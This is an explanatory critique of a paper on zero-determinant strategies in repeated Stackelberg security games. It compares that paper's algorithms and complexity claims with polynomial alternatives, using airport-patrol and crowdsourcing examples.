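Cheng and colleagues' second program gives a different answer for this game. It maximizes the defender's payoff over all points on the line that some mixture of outcomes could produce. Every one of these lines passes through the point where both players get 0, so the program reports a payoff of 0, half a point better than the SSE, which their own theorem rules out. The proof assumes that some best response by the attacker leads to the chosen point, but on a line that slopes this way, a best-responding attacker goes as far as possible in the other direction. Since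 all the lines tie at 0, the program could return the strategy that loses 3.

### Reacting to odds instead of actions

The line condition arises because the defender reacts to where the resource actually was. Ueda and Fujita (2025) show in *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* that a player who can treat a mixed strategy as a single action can force more relations. Dimou and McAvoy prove that a player who reacts to the opponent's last action and the player's own mixed strategy from the last round can force any relation that a player with unlimited memory could. One can check with an LP, in polynomial time, whether a player can force a given relation.

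In a security game, the defender then needs one coverage that keeps the balance at or below zero at every target and another that keeps it at or above zero at every target. The uncovered payoffs no longer have to lie on a line.

One coverage is enough if it makes the balance zero everywhere. Ueda and Fujita call this a one-point strategy, because the player repeats the same odds in every round. The weighted mixture for the five-terminal airport, for example, gives the attacker 4 at every terminal, so a defender who draws from it every morning fixes the attacker's average payoff at 4. The mixture does not fix the defender's payoff, so the defender still needs a safety margin.

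### Is the exponential cost inherent?

The case for ZD strategies depends on the claim that the SSE is too hard to compute. *Equalizer zero-determinant strategy in discounted repeated Stackelberg asymmetric game* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, states that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of states. The 2026 paper goes further and calls this exponential growth "inherent to the underlying problem", not just a result of how the program is written.

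The figure 2^(K³) is a worst-case bound for one formulation. Cheng and colleagues' mixed-integer program has a binary variable for each target the attacker might strike after each possible last round, so it has K³ variables and 2^(K³) ways to set them. Most of these settings don't describe a strategy, because the attacker strikes exactly one target in each round. With five targets, only about 3 × 10¹⁷ of the 4 × 10³⁷ settings do, and branch and bound can skip many of those too. ERASER also has binary variables, and the game it solves is still easy.

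As further support, Cheng and colleagues cite proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for stochastic games, in which the players' choices in each round determine which of several games they play next. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012) point out in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* that, in ordinary two-player games, finding an optimal strategy to commit to is not hard in the way that finding a Nash equilibrium is.

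Letchford and colleagues proved that computing the best commitment is NP-hard in stochastic games. Their proofs rely on moving between many different games. One uses a separate game for every clause and variable of a logical formula, and another uses two for every item in a knapsack problem. A repeated security game has the same payoffs in every round, so these proofs do not apply to it. Even for stochastic games, they found a polynomial-time approximation for a leader who can send the other player signals during play.

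Cheng and colleagues' program follows the one in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012), which was designed for that broader class of games. Finding the best strategy that remembers exactly one round may still be hard, and these results don't settle the question. But the defender doesn't need to restrict their memory this way, and the problem is easy without the restriction.

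### Two polynomial alternatives

The simplest option is to compute the SSE of the one-round game and draw the defender's action from the same probabilities in every round. Past draws then don't help the attacker predict the next one, so the attacker can do no better than strike the best target each time. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2022), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, note that this earns the leader the one-round SSE value on average. For the game that Cheng and colleagues study, with one resource that can protect any target, ORIGAMI finds the coverage almost instantly even for thousands of targets. The timing tests compared the ZD algorithm only with the large mixed-integer program, not with this option.

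A defender who remembers past rounds can make threats and promises, and so can sometimes do better than by repeating the one-round SSE. Collina and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A leader who commits for a single round can get only 1. Over many rounds, the leader can promise to cooperate occasionally and threaten to defect forever if the follower stops cooperating.

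Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, showed that an LP finds the best such commitment when the game goes on forever. Collina and colleagues use a similar LP for games with a fixed number of rounds. It has two steps:

1. Compute the follower's threat value, the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold a follower who plays a best response.
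2. Find the mixture of outcomes that gives the leader the highest average payoff while the follower still gets at least the threat value.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat value is 1. In the best mixture, both players cooperate a third of the time, and the rest of the time the leader defects while the follower cooperates. The follower averages 1 and the leader averages 13/3, or about 4.33.

The same calculation works for the five-terminal airport with its two dog teams. Only ten outcomes matter, since a strike at each terminal is either covered or uncovered. The threat value is 4 because the weighted mixture holds the attacker to 4 and no other mixture holds them lower. The best plan repeats every three days.

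| Day | Attacker strikes | Dogs there? | Attacker gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terminal 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Terminal 4 | no | 6 | −3 |
| 3 | Terminal 4 | no | 6 | −3 |

The attacker averages 4 and the defender averages −5/3, compared with −2.2 from repeating the one-round SSE. If the attacker departs from the plan, the defender switches permanently to the weighted mixture, and the attacker averages at most 4 from then on. No defender strategy can average more than −5/3 in the long run, so remembering the past improves this defender's average by at most about 0.53 a day. In the two-target game the defender gains nothing from it, because the LP gives −0.5, the same as the one-round value.

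The airport plan is mathematically sound but absurd as police work, because it requires the attacker to come to terminal 1 every third day to be caught. It makes sense only against an attacker who strikes many times, cares about long-run payoffs and trusts the defender to keep to the schedule. Someone who repeatedly probes a computer network fits this description better than a terrorist who strikes once, but even against the network attacker, a defender would probably choose to repeat the one-round SSE.

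When the number of rounds is fixed, the attacker may be tempted to abandon the plan near the end. Collina and colleagues therefore order the outcomes from the one the attacker likes least to the one it likes most. For T rounds, one of their two algorithms comes within an amount proportional to 1/T of the LP's value, but the constant can be exponential in the number of actions. The other avoids that constant, but its error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/T^0.25. With three players, even approximating the best commitment is NP-hard.

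### The strongest case for ZD strategies

An SSE is designed for an attacker who plays a best response. A ZD relation holds against any opponent, even an irrational one, so the defender does not have to predict what the opponent will do. Cheng and colleagues' best evidence for this advantage is their second example, which is about paying for online work.

A requester posts K tasks, such as labelling images, and checks one of them in each round while a worker chooses which to work on. The worker switched between honest and malicious behaviour every 50, 20 or 10 rounds. The requester's average payoff fluctuated less under the ZD strategy than under the SSE when the worker started out honest, and was also higher when the worker started out malicious.

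The existence condition is much easier to meet here than in a security game. If the requester does not check an honest worker's task, the worker gets 0 and the requester loses the cost of checking, whichever task it is. The uncovered points are therefore all the same point, so they lie on one line for any number of tasks. Checking an honest worker also benefits both sides. If checked work earns the requester four times the worker's pay on one task and twice the worker's pay on another, the requester can force its own gain to be three times the worker's. An honest worker who tries to earn more then also earns more for the requester.

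But a malicious worker has different payoffs. The strategy constrains how often each task is checked while the worker is working on it, and this produces the guaranteed relation only for the payoffs that the requester assumed. If the requester assumed an honest worker, the theorem gives no guarantee about the requester's actual payoff once the worker turns malicious, so the evidence for an advantage after a switch comes only from the simulations.

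The simulations also compare the ZD strategy with an SSE that was not designed for the change being simulated. A requester who expects two kinds of worker can treat them as two attacker types with known probabilities and find the best fixed odds by solving one LP for each pair of responses, or 225 small LPs with 15 tasks. Cheng and colleagues did not test this method.
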